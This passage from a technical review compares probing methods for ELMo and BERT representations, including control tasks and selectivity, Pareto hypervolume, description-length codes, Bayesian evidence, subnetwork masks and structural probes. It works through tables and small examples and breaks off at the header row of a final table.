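Every method except dropout and early stopping produced some MLP that was both accurate and selective, but only over a narrow range of settings. Linear probes were fairly selective without any search over settings. Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, are larger than they need to be. Some later researchers have chosen smaller ones, such as the single layer of 50 hidden units in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a compromise between memorising and missing nonlinear features. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of current language models, trains both an MLP and a linear probe with weight decay, and cites Hewitt and Liang in support of the linear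 probe.

### Why a linear probe memorises so much

The probe's size and the frequency of common words help explain why a linear probe reaches an accuracy as high as 71.2% on random labels. With 45 tags and 1,024 activations, its matrix has 46,080 weights. If each word type always had the same vector, and these vectors were linearly independent, the probe could fit any labels for up to 1,024 word types. The vocabulary is much larger, but accuracy is calculated over tokens, and a small number of very common words make up a large share of any text, so a probe can score well by getting those words right.

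A word's vector in ELMo's contextual layers changes from sentence to sentence, so the probe also has to identify the word despite this variation. This is fairly easy. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained an MLP with 64 hidden units to identify which of 8,282 words a vector belongs to. Its accuracy on vectors from ELMo's first contextual layer was 81%.

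The rank limit works because real tags need far fewer directions than random labels. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, repeated both control tasks on ELMo and BERT. Their unrestricted linear probe scored 97% on tagging and 70% on the control task for ELMo's first contextual layer, close to the original figures. They also projected the vectors onto d dimensions, trained an MLP on them, and found the smallest d that came within five points of the best accuracy. Tagging needed 5 dimensions, while its control task needed 256. A network that has learned something about grammar stores words with the same tag in similar ways, so a few directions are enough to separate the tags, but random labels are assigned without regard to these similarities.

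### Dependency edges

The case for simple probes is weaker on dependency edges. The table again gives results for ELMo's first contextual layer. Hewitt and Liang used the control task to choose the last setting for each probe.

| Probe | Setting | Edges | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
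| MLP, one hidden layer | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | dropout 0.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 50 hidden units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The running text of the paper gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, which is the figure with dropout.

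With default settings, the MLPs beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 and 4.9 points. Hewitt and Liang note that MLPs remain the most accurate probes after tuning for selectivity, and infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax trees. After tuning, however, only the MLP with two hidden layers beats the bilinear probe, by 1.8 points. The MLP with one hidden layer scores half a point lower than the bilinear probe. The larger MLP's lead could also come from parsing that the probe does itself, which the control task cannot rule out because it only measures memorisation.

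Higher selectivity doesn't always mean less memorising. Weight decay raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 7.9, but only because accuracy on the real edges rose by 2.0 points, while control accuracy also rose, by 0.7. Dropout cut control accuracy by almost nine points and still improved accuracy on the real edges. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless chose weight decay for their tuned bilinear probe because it gave higher accuracy. Anyone who picks settings by hand in this way has to decide how many points of accuracy a point of selectivity is worth, since the selectivity measure doesn't determine that trade-off.

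High control scores are less surprising for dependency edges than for tagging, because there are only three behaviours to memorise. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this makes the control task too easy. In ELMo's first contextual layer, the control task needed 17 dimensions and the real task 13, so a rank limit could hardly separate the two. Training on fewer sentences made tagging probes more selective, but it did not help on dependency edges, where it substantially lowered accuracy on the real task.

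### Comparing layers

Several earlier studies had found that ELMo's first contextual layer gives better part-of-speech scores than its second. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this, but found that the second layer has higher selectivity. They also tested a version of ELMo that keeps the trained word vectors but passes them through contextual layers with random weights.

| Representation | Linear: tagging | Linear: selectivity | MLP: tagging | MLP: selectivity |
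|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextual layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify words in it more easily and use them to guess the tag. This could explain the first layer's lead of 0.6 points even if the second layer represents parts of speech just as well. With an MLP probe, the second layer does slightly worse than random contextual layers, so accuracy alone might suggest that it contains nothing of interest. But because words are harder to identify in the second layer, Hewitt and Liang argue that probes there must get their accuracy from something the network learned. In his blog post, Hewitt adds that the reversal does not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

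The reversal is also less general than the paper claims. It holds for both tagging probes and for the MLP on dependency edges, but not for the bilinear probe, whose selectivity is 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

Selectivity is a poor way to rank layers because a layer can score well simply by making words harder to identify. In Hernandez and Andreas's experiments on BERT, a linear probe's accuracy on the tagging control task fell from 74% on the fixed word vectors to 53% at layer 12, the last. Real tagging accuracy peaked at 91% in layer 8 and dropped to 88% in layer 12. Selectivity therefore kept rising, from 31 points at layer 8 to 35 at layer 12, although the probe had become worse at tagging.

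### Smaller training sets

Hewitt and Liang took the idea of cutting the training set from Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), which used it to compare trained and untrained LSTMs. An LSTM is a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Zhang and Bowman's probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. It predicted the 45 part-of-speech tags and also 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. A further baseline gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

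| Task | Training sentences used | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

The two LSTM columns show results for the first layer, and the language model had trained on 63 million sentences. With all the labels, training the network seems to add only three points to part-of-speech accuracy. With 1% of them, it adds twenty, and the untrained network does worse than the simple rule. In Zhang and Bowman's explanation, an untrained LSTM mixes each word with its neighbours in a random but recoverable way. Given enough examples, the probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags.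 With few examples it can't, and the mixing makes the tags harder to predict. With 1% of the labels, the untrained LSTM's random word vectors gave 79.1% accuracy, more than its first layer did.

They tested this explanation by training probes to identify a nearby word from a single vector. The untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one, so the trained networks' better tagging cannot come from recording the neighbouring words more exactly.

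A smaller training set does not always favour the representation with more linguistic structure. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared BERT's sixth layer with its fixed word vectors on two tasks: naming the relation between a word and its head, and deciding whether one word is the head of another. The sixth layer did better with enough data, but the fixed vectors did better with up to 1,024 examples on the first task and up to 512 on the second. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer towards a single unit also narrowed the sixth layer's lead. If strict limits on a probe revealed what the network had learned, the lead should have grown. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the probe starts with simple clues, such as the word "the", which are easiest to find in the fixed vectors.

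The two results conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and Bowman's smallest training set had several hundred sentences, and so thousands of labelled words. They also compared a trained network with an untrained one, while Kunz and Kuhlmann compared two layers of the same trained network. With very small training sets, a probe's accuracy reflects how quickly it learns, which can depend on irrelevant details. Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each of ELMo's fixed word vectors to a copy of itself, doubling its length from 512 to 1,024. The copy added no information, and the final accuracy hardly changed (72.7% against 72.9%). Yet with up to about 2,000 examples, the doubled vectors gave higher accuracy than ELMo's first contextual layer, which the original vectors never did. Doubling gives the probe two weights for every activation, so each training step changes its scores more, which may be why it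 learned faster.

### A repeat on verb classes

*Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (Yi, Bruno and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on BERT with a different property. The property was whether a verb fits the pattern "sprayed the wall with paint", as "spray" does but "pour" does not. The probe predicted this for each of 343 verbs from BERT's average vector for the verb. The study also covers three other language models and further patterns, but it varied the probe's constraints only for BERT with this pattern.

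| Probe | Default: accuracy | Default: selectivity | Best selectivity found | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.5 | 42.0 | 43.1 | L2 strength 0.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 98.5 | 39.7 | 42.0 | L2 strength 1 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 98.8 | 39.7 | 42.0 | L2 strength 1 |

Limiting the dimensions to between 20 and 500 or adding an L2 penalty hardly changed accuracy. Training on a tenth of the verbs lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 86.9%. Yi and colleagues conclude that a linear probe is a good choice because it is the most selective, and that limiting dimensions, training data or weights increases selectivity. They still left their linear probe unregularised because no setting improved its selectivity by much more than a point.

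These selectivity figures do not measure memorising in the way Hewitt and Liang's do. Each verb has only one vector here, the test verbs do not appear in the training data, and the control labels are random, so memorising could not help a probe predict the test verbs' control labels. The linear probe's control accuracy is 98.5 − 42.0 = 56.5%. About 29% of the verbs allow the pattern, so a probe that guessed at random in the same proportions would be right 58% of the time (0.29² + 0.71²). The selectivity of 42 points is therefore roughly the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and the accuracy of guessing.

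The measure may favour probes that overfit. A heavily regularised probe that ignored the random labels would always choose the more common label and be right about 71% of the time, which would lower its selectivity. This may be why the linear probes with only 20 or 100 dimensions were less selective than the one with 300. With default settings, the linear probe's 2.3-point advantage over the MLPs amounts to only about eight verbs. The experiment does show that a linear probe can predict this property of unseen verbs as accurately as an MLP.

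### What selectivity misses

Selectivity is the difference between two probes' scores on two tasks. It does not measure how much of one score comes from memorising and how much from information in the network's representation. Low selectivity shows only that memorising could explain the score. An MLP that can memorise 93% of random labels might still learn real tags without memorising any, because an easier rule may work on the representation.

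It also leaves out how much a probe could gain by memorising on the real task. The most-frequent-tag rule in Zhang and Bowman's study gets 89.9% of part-of-speech tags right without using context, but only 71.6% of supertags. A probe with the same capacity to memorise could inflate its score much more on the first task than on the second, and a control task's random labels do not reveal this difference.

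A probe can also work out a property from the neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann could recover the next word from a single BERT vector 62% of the time at layer 3, and the previous word 51% of the time at layer 2. From ELMo's first contextual layer, they recovered either neighbour about 44% of the time. So one vector can give a probe access to much of the surrounding phrase. They argue that before claiming to have found linguistic structure, researchers should rule out that the probe uses only the identity of these words. Control tasks cannot rule this out, since their labels depend on only one word. Untrained networks are a better baseline because they also mix in context, but Kunz and Kuhlmann object that a trained network may simply store the same neighbours in a more useful form.

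Hernandez and Andreas applied a control task to pairs of words. The real task was to name the relation between a word and its head, and the control task gave each pair of word types one of 45 random labels. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 96% on the real relations and 23% on the random ones. Pairs recur much less often than single words, so there is less to memorise. The probe therefore probably didn't memorise the relations pair by pair, but it could still have learned a general rule for combining the two words.

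Even a highly selective probe can compute a property itself. The MLP with two hidden units from the XOR example is too small to memorise random labels for thousands of words, so its selectivity would be high, but it can still compare features that the network stores separately.

Hewitt and Liang may have seen this happen when they compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling nouns from adjectives, such as "rental" in "rental equipment", which the corpus labels as an adjective. But they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the corpus labels it as singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that the MLPs separately detected signs of a plural and of a proper name, then combined them into a category that the network had not assigned to the word.

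## Experiments that measure accuracy and complexity together

Hewitt and Liang decided by hand how much accuracy to give up for a more selective probe. Later researchers tried to avoid that decision by reporting complexity next to accuracy, or by combining the two in one number. They disagree about what makes a probe complex, and their measures sometimes rank the same representations differently.

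### The Pareto frontier

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues train many probes on each representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form the representation's Pareto frontier, and the area under it is the Pareto hypervolume.

Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and a representation has three probes, with complexities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and accuracies of 60%, 90% and 80%. The third probe is not on the frontier, because the second is simpler and more accurate. The hypervolume is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.72. Another representation, with a single probe of complexity 0.1 and accuracy 80%, has the same hypervolume, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This second representation is better only for researchers who want a probe simpler than 0.4. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise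 researchers to publish the curves along with the hypervolume.

For linear probes, they measure complexity by the nuclear norm of W (the sum of its singular values) or by its rank. For each language, task and representation, they train about 50 probes with different nuclear norm penalties and 50 with different rank limits. Neither measure applies to MLPs, so for these they shuffle the labels of all the words in the training set, retrain the same kind of probe, and record its accuracy on that training set. Unlike in a control task, two occurrences of "dog" can have different labels, so the probe has to memorise individual occurrences.

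This measure depends on the representation as well as the probe. fastText has one fixed vector per word, so no probe can give two occurrences of "dog" different labels. BERT's vector for "dog" changes with the sentence, so the same MLP can memorise more labels with BERT than with fastText, and it tends to count as more complex.

### Why simplicity alone rewards one-hot vectors

The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech labels, with BERT first, then fastText, then one-hot vectors, which only identify the word.

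| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.70 / 0.57 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.75 / 0.70 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.59 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.69 / 0.52 |

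Pimentel and colleagues report that under the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The one-hot hypervolume is slightly below BERT's in all three languages, so this can be true only if it means that at least one of the two beats BERT at each level. One-hot vectors lead where the limit on the probe is strictest.

One-hot vectors lead with the simplest probes because a word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech. A lookup table that gives each word its most common label in the training data is right 83% to 87% of the time in four of the languages and 72% in Marathi. A very simple probe can't use much more than the word's identity, and one-hot vectors contain only that. BERT's vectors also identify the word, but they mix this with information about its context. A researcher who always preferred the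 simplest probe would therefore conclude that an arbitrary code for words represents grammar better than BERT.

The experiment probably exaggerates the one-hot vectors' advantage. Despite their name, these vectors start random and are trained with the probe, while all the other vectors stay fixed. The nuclear norm covers only W, so the probe can lengthen the word vectors instead of enlarging W. In Basque, fixed random vectors, which also only identify the word, score 0.58 under the nuclear norm, compared with 0.84 for the trainable ones. With shuffled labels, the order reverses, and the fixed vectors score 0.63 against 0.57 for the trainable ones, probably because trainable vectors also help a probe memorise.

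Pimentel and colleagues derive their nuclear norm penalty from a normal prior over W, which connects it to description length, the measure used in the next method. As noted earlier, that prior gives weight decay instead, and the two penalties can rank matrices differently. Weight decay penalises a matrix with singular values 5 and 0 as much as one with singular values 3 and 4, but their nuclear norms are 5 and 7. Only the nuclear norm favours the first matrix, which depends on a single direction of its input.

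### A harder task

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech labelling is too easy to show what BERT adds, and propose parsing whole sentences instead. Their parsing probe passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for its role as a head and one for its role as a dependent. It then multiplies the results to score every word as a possible head of every other. The hypervolumes, with shuffled labels as the measure of complexity, are:

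| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Fixed random vectors | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| One-hot vectors | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In English, BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.04 on part-of-speech labels to 0.17 on parsing. On parsing, fastText hardly beats random vectors, so its pretraining adds little to what the word's identity already provides. Marathi is the exception, with fastText slightly ahead of BERT. Even on parsing, the harder task, simplicity alone is a poor criterion for choosing a probe, because one-hot vectors again did best under the strictest limits when Pimentel and colleagues measured probe complexity by nuclear norm.

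### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the representations. Sending the labels with a trained probe takes few bits if the probe predicts them well, but the receiver doesn't have that probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

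The online code does this without sending any weights. Sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next one. If the probe gives a label probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits. Sender and receiver then retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and repeat the process until the receiver has every label.

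Suppose there are 16 labels, each with two possible values, and the blocks end after labels 2, 4, 8 and 16. To simplify the arithmetic, assume each probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels | Probe trained on | Representation A: probability | A: bits | Representation B: probability | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 50% | 2.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 labels | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 2.00 |
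| 5–8 | 4 labels | 90% | 0.61 | 60% | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 95% | 0.59 | 95% | 0.59 |
| Total | | | 3.84 | | 7.54 |

Without a probe, encoding all 16 labels would take 16 bits. The final probe is equally good on both representations, but B's code is almost twice as long because the probe took longer to learn. Voita and Titov subtract the code length of the labels under a probe trained on all the data, and interpret the remainder as the code length of the probe itself. If that final probe gives every correct label a probability of 95%, the labels take 1.18 bits, which leaves 2.66 bits for the probe on A and 6.36 for the probe on B.

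Their other method, the variational code, includes the weights explicitly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and adds to the code length the KL divergence between that distribution and a prior agreed in advance. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions adds little to that length, because the sender needs to specify it only roughly. Voita and Titov use a prior that also removes unneeded hidden units during training.

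### Where code length and accuracy differ

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using the MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units that had been very unselective in the original experiment. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Online code, tagging | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
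| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the fixed word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags. A random label depends only on the word, while a real tag can also change with the context, which a fixed vector does not contain. The random labels need a code 1.7 times as long, which shows that they were harder to learn. Voita and Titov say that accuracy is wrong here and description length is right, but both results are correct.

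Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the first contextual layer had higher tagging accuracy than the second (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another seed the order reversed (97.38% against 97.48%). The code lengths of the two layers differed clearly for all five seeds. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the fixed word vectors was sometimes higher for the real tags and sometimes for the random labels, but the real tags always had the shorter code.

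With variational probes, the difference in complexity appears in the number of hidden units left after training. On the first contextual layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260. Counting the parameters of the original design, as Ferreira and colleagues do for MLPs, would give both probes the same complexity.

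Voita and Titov also compared the trained ELMo with a version whose contextual layers had random weights. On part-of-speech tags from a different data set, accuracy in the first contextual layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. For phrase types, such as noun phrase, the code grew from 570,000 to 1,081,000 bits.

The results from the two codes agree less well than Voita and Titov suggest. For deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter on the untrained second layer than on the trained one (54,300 bits against 56,800), but the online code was longer (65,000 against 55,000). On named entities and on relations between nouns, the variational code was shorter for the trained model's first contextual layer than for its second, while the online code was slightly shorter for the second.

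### What the online code measures

A probe's code length depends on how much data there is to send. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that more data can change which representation scores better. In their example, each input is a string of d bits, and the label is the parity of a fixed but unknown subset of them (whether the subset has an odd number of ones). One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw string.

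Let d be 100 and let the copy be wrong 10% of the time. A probe that predicts from the copy is right 90% of the time from the start, and its code takes 0.47 bits per label. A probe that solves linear equations on the raw string performs at chance until it has about 100 independent examples. Its code takes about 100 bits for these examples and almost none for later ones. With 150 labels, the raw string gives higher accuracy but the copy gives a shorter code, at about 70 bits against 100. The raw string gives the shorter code only after about 213 labels.

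Whitney and colleagues ask researchers to set a tolerance in advance, meaning the loss at which the task counts as solved. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above that tolerance, and sample complexity counts the examples a probe needs to reach it. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the raw string has a surplus of about 90 bits, while the noisy copy's surplus grows without limit because its probe never reaches the tolerance. Once the data set is large enough, its size affects neither measure, but both depend on the tolerance the researcher chooses.

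The online code also depends on the training procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code has no explicit complexity penalty, since the sender never transmits the model. Anything that makes a probe learn faster shortens the code. Doubling ELMo vectors, as Kunz and Kuhlmann did, added no information but improved accuracy with few examples, so the doubled vectors would probably have a shorter code than the originals.

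Voita and Titov's interpretation of the remainder as a measure of the probe's complexity now has some theoretical support. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study this remainder, which is the online code length minus the final network's loss on the same labels. They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the remainder is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. Their code gives shorter descriptions to weights that the training procedure produces more often. A strongly regularised probe usually leaves some training labels unfitted, so the theorem may not apply to it. The remainder is also only an upper bound on the description length, so a large remainder does not prove that the probe is complicated. Researchers continue to use the method on language models, for example in *Evaluation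 Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

### Letting the data set the weight decay

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, choose a probe by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability it assigns to the training labels, averaged over weights drawn from a prior. Evidence is closely related to description length. The probability of all the labels is the product of each label's probability given the earlier ones, so −log₂ of the evidence is the online code length for a probe that averages over all weights and updates after every label. The variational code gives an upper bound on this length.

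The evidence can be used to choose the strength of weight decay without held-out data. Suppose a squared-error probe has a single weight, whose least-squares estimate is 2 with an error variance of 1. Weight decay of strength λ corresponds to a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Under this prior, the least-squares estimate has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ + 1, and the evidence is proportional to the density of that distribution at 2.

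| λ | Variance of the estimate | Density at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.055 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0.121 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.039 |

Strong decay makes a weight as large as 2 unlikely. Weak decay spreads the prior over a wide range of weights, most of which would predict the labels badly. The density is highest when the variance equals the squared estimate, 4, which happens when λ is 1/3. If the estimate had been 0.5, its square would be below the error variance, and it would be best to fix the weight at zero.

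Immer and colleagues applied this method to 28 tasks. They considered linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and chose the best probe for each representation. Even a linear probe can be too complex for its task. On German part-of-speech data with BERT, linear probes with too little weight decay had lower evidence and a wider gap between training and test loss.

This led them to conjecture that the best probes are linear ones with most of their weights switched off. They tested this on English part-of-speech labels by giving each weight of a linear probe its own strength of decay. The strengths fell into two groups, one high enough to effectively set the weights to zero. This suggests that the best linear probe is sparse, but the test included only linear probes, so it can't show whether the best probe is linear. In comparisons of linear probes with MLPs on properties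 of single words and on dependency relations, the probe with the highest evidence was usually an MLP, except on random vectors. Linear probes had the highest evidence on two of the sentence tasks, but there they may have ignored the representation and predicted the most common answer.

Random vectors never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. fastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense in every language and for all the word-level tasks in Turkish, where words take long strings of endings. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to how fastText builds a word's vector from its parts. BERT did better on dependency relations in all six languages they tested.

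They say that their method, unlike Pareto probing, does not depend on a choice of complexity measure. But it depends on the prior, an objection Pimentel and colleagues had raised against description length. Any prior makes some functions more probable than others, so a researcher can favour a kind of probe by choosing the prior. Giving each weight its own regularisation strength also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, as in sparse probes.

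### Probes made by removing weights

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, look for a smaller network inside BERT that performs the task. They keep BERT's weights fixed and multiply them by masks, which can switch off weights individually or in groups. During training, each mask takes random values between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts how likely it is to be zero. A penalty on the expected share of nonzero masks favours smaller subnetworks. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same method and rounds each mask to 0 or 1 at the end.

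Cao and colleagues compared this with an MLP probe that has one hidden layer. They tested both probes on the pretrained model, on a version with a random encoder but the original word vectors, and on a version with random weights throughout.

| Task | Probe | Pretrained | Random encoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
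| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that subnetwork probes find more in trained models and learn less by themselves. Their results support the first claim on all three tasks, but clearly support the second only for named entities in the fully random model. With a random encoder, the two probes differ by about a point at most, and on part-of-speech labels the subnetwork probe does slightly better on both random models.

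They also plotted accuracy against complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to send the probe. Each mask takes one bit, and each MLP weight takes between 1 and 32. To vary the complexity, they let a mask cover anything from a single weight to a whole matrix, and limited the rank of the MLP's hidden layer. Subnetworks were more accurate at every complexity, even when each MLP weight was counted as only one bit. On part-of-speech tagging and parsing, the subnetworks did well with only 72 bits, one for each of BERT's large matrices, while the MLP's accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits.

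The count excludes the trained classification layer on top of both probes. For the 17 universal part-of-speech tags and BERT's 768 activations, this layer has about 13,000 weights. Without any masks, it is an ordinary linear probe, which would count as zero bits but is not included in the comparison. A low-rank MLP reduces the activations to a few directions before the classification layer, while the 72-bit subnetwork passes all 768 to it. This bottleneck in the MLP may explain some of the accuracy gap at low complexity.

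Masks can also give a network new abilities. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks alone adapted an image classifier to new tasks. With one mask per weight, training their probe would involve setting 42 million bits. Even a small subnetwork can compute something that the full network does not, since removing weights changes what the remaining ones do.

### Where the rankings disagree

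| Measure | A probe is complex if | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | W has large singular values | word vectors trained with the probe |
| Rank | it reads many directions | the size of its weights |
| Shuffled labels | it can memorise arbitrary labels | how much it memorises on the real task |
| Online code | it needs many examples | the form of the final probe |
| Bayesian evidence | its prior covers many functions that fit badly | functions outside the prior |
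| Subnetwork bits | it has many masks | the classification layer |

In the Pareto results for part-of-speech labels, BERT leads fastText in English and trails it in Turkish under all three complexity measures. In Basque, Finnish and Marathi, the result depends on the measure. In Finnish, for example, fastText leads by 0.04 under the nuclear norm, BERT leads by 0.02 under rank, and the two tie when complexity is measured with shuffled labels. Rescaling the activations changes the nuclear norm but not the rank, which may explain part of the disagreement.

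Selectivity and description length rank ELMo's contextual layers in opposite orders. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes were more selective on the second layer, whereas both of Voita and Titov's codes were shorter on the first. Making words harder to identify can raise a layer's selectivity, but it does not by itself shorten the code for the real tags. That code is shorter if identifying the word helps a probe learn the tags quickly.

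The measures also rank linear probes differently. Linear probes score higher on selectivity because they memorise fewer random labels. On the word-level and dependency tasks, Bayesian evidence is usually higher for an MLP, because a linear probe that fits the labels poorly has low evidence however simple it is. Neither result shows whether the network itself performs the nonlinear step that the MLP adds.

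## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on trained networks

When an MLP probe scores higher than a linear probe on the same activations, the network may encode the property nonlinearly, the MLP may be computing the answer itself, or the researcher may have chosen a label that the network doesn't use. In two well-known comparisons, researchers first misinterpreted the gap between the probes.

### The structural probe

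The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of steps from one to the other. Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe in 2019 to recover these distances from a language model's vectors. The probe multiplies each word's vector by a trained matrix B and uses the squared distance between the results,

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖²,

as its estimate of the tree distance. Prim's algorithm then builds a tree from these estimates by repeatedly adding the word closest to those already in it.

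Squaring the distances matters because unsquared distances cannot reproduce some simple trees. In "She gave him flowers", the other three words all attach to "gave", so each is one step from "gave" and two steps from the others. With unsquared distances, "gave" would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of the other three, which is impossible. With squared distances, the probe can put "gave" at the origin and the other words one unit away along three perpendicular directions. The squared distances are then 1 from "gave" to each other word and 2 between any two of the others, which matches the tree.

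Researchers call this a linear probe because B is a linear map, but its output is a sum of the squares of weighted sums of the activations. The output is therefore a polynomial of degree 2, which places the probe at degree 2 in the hierarchy that Lee and Kondor later proposed.

### A kernel version

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason to expect BERT to encode syntax linearly. They wanted a nonlinear probe with no more parameters than the original, so they used kernels. A kernel κ gives the product of two vectors after a nonlinear map, without computing the map itself. The squared distance after that map is

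κ(hᵢ, hᵢ) − 2κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) + κ(hⱼ, hⱼ).

Setting κ to (Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ) gives back the original probe. The group also tried a polynomial kernel, a sigmoid kernel and the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) = exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

They regularised the matrix A = BᵀB in two ways, penalising either the sum of A's squared entries or A's trace. The trace of BᵀB equals the sum of B's squared entries, so the second penalty is weight decay on B. It pushes A towards low rank, just as weight decay on two factor matrices acts as a nuclear norm penalty on their product. The published results do not separate the effect of these penalties from that of the kernel.

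The probes use multilingual BERT's final layer in six languages, with at most 12,000 sentences per language. The attachment score is the percentage of tree edges that the probe predicts correctly, ignoring direction. The rank correlation compares the order of all predicted distances with the true order.

| Language | Attachment score, linear | Attachment score, RBF | Gain | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, RBF |
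|---|---|---|---|---|---|
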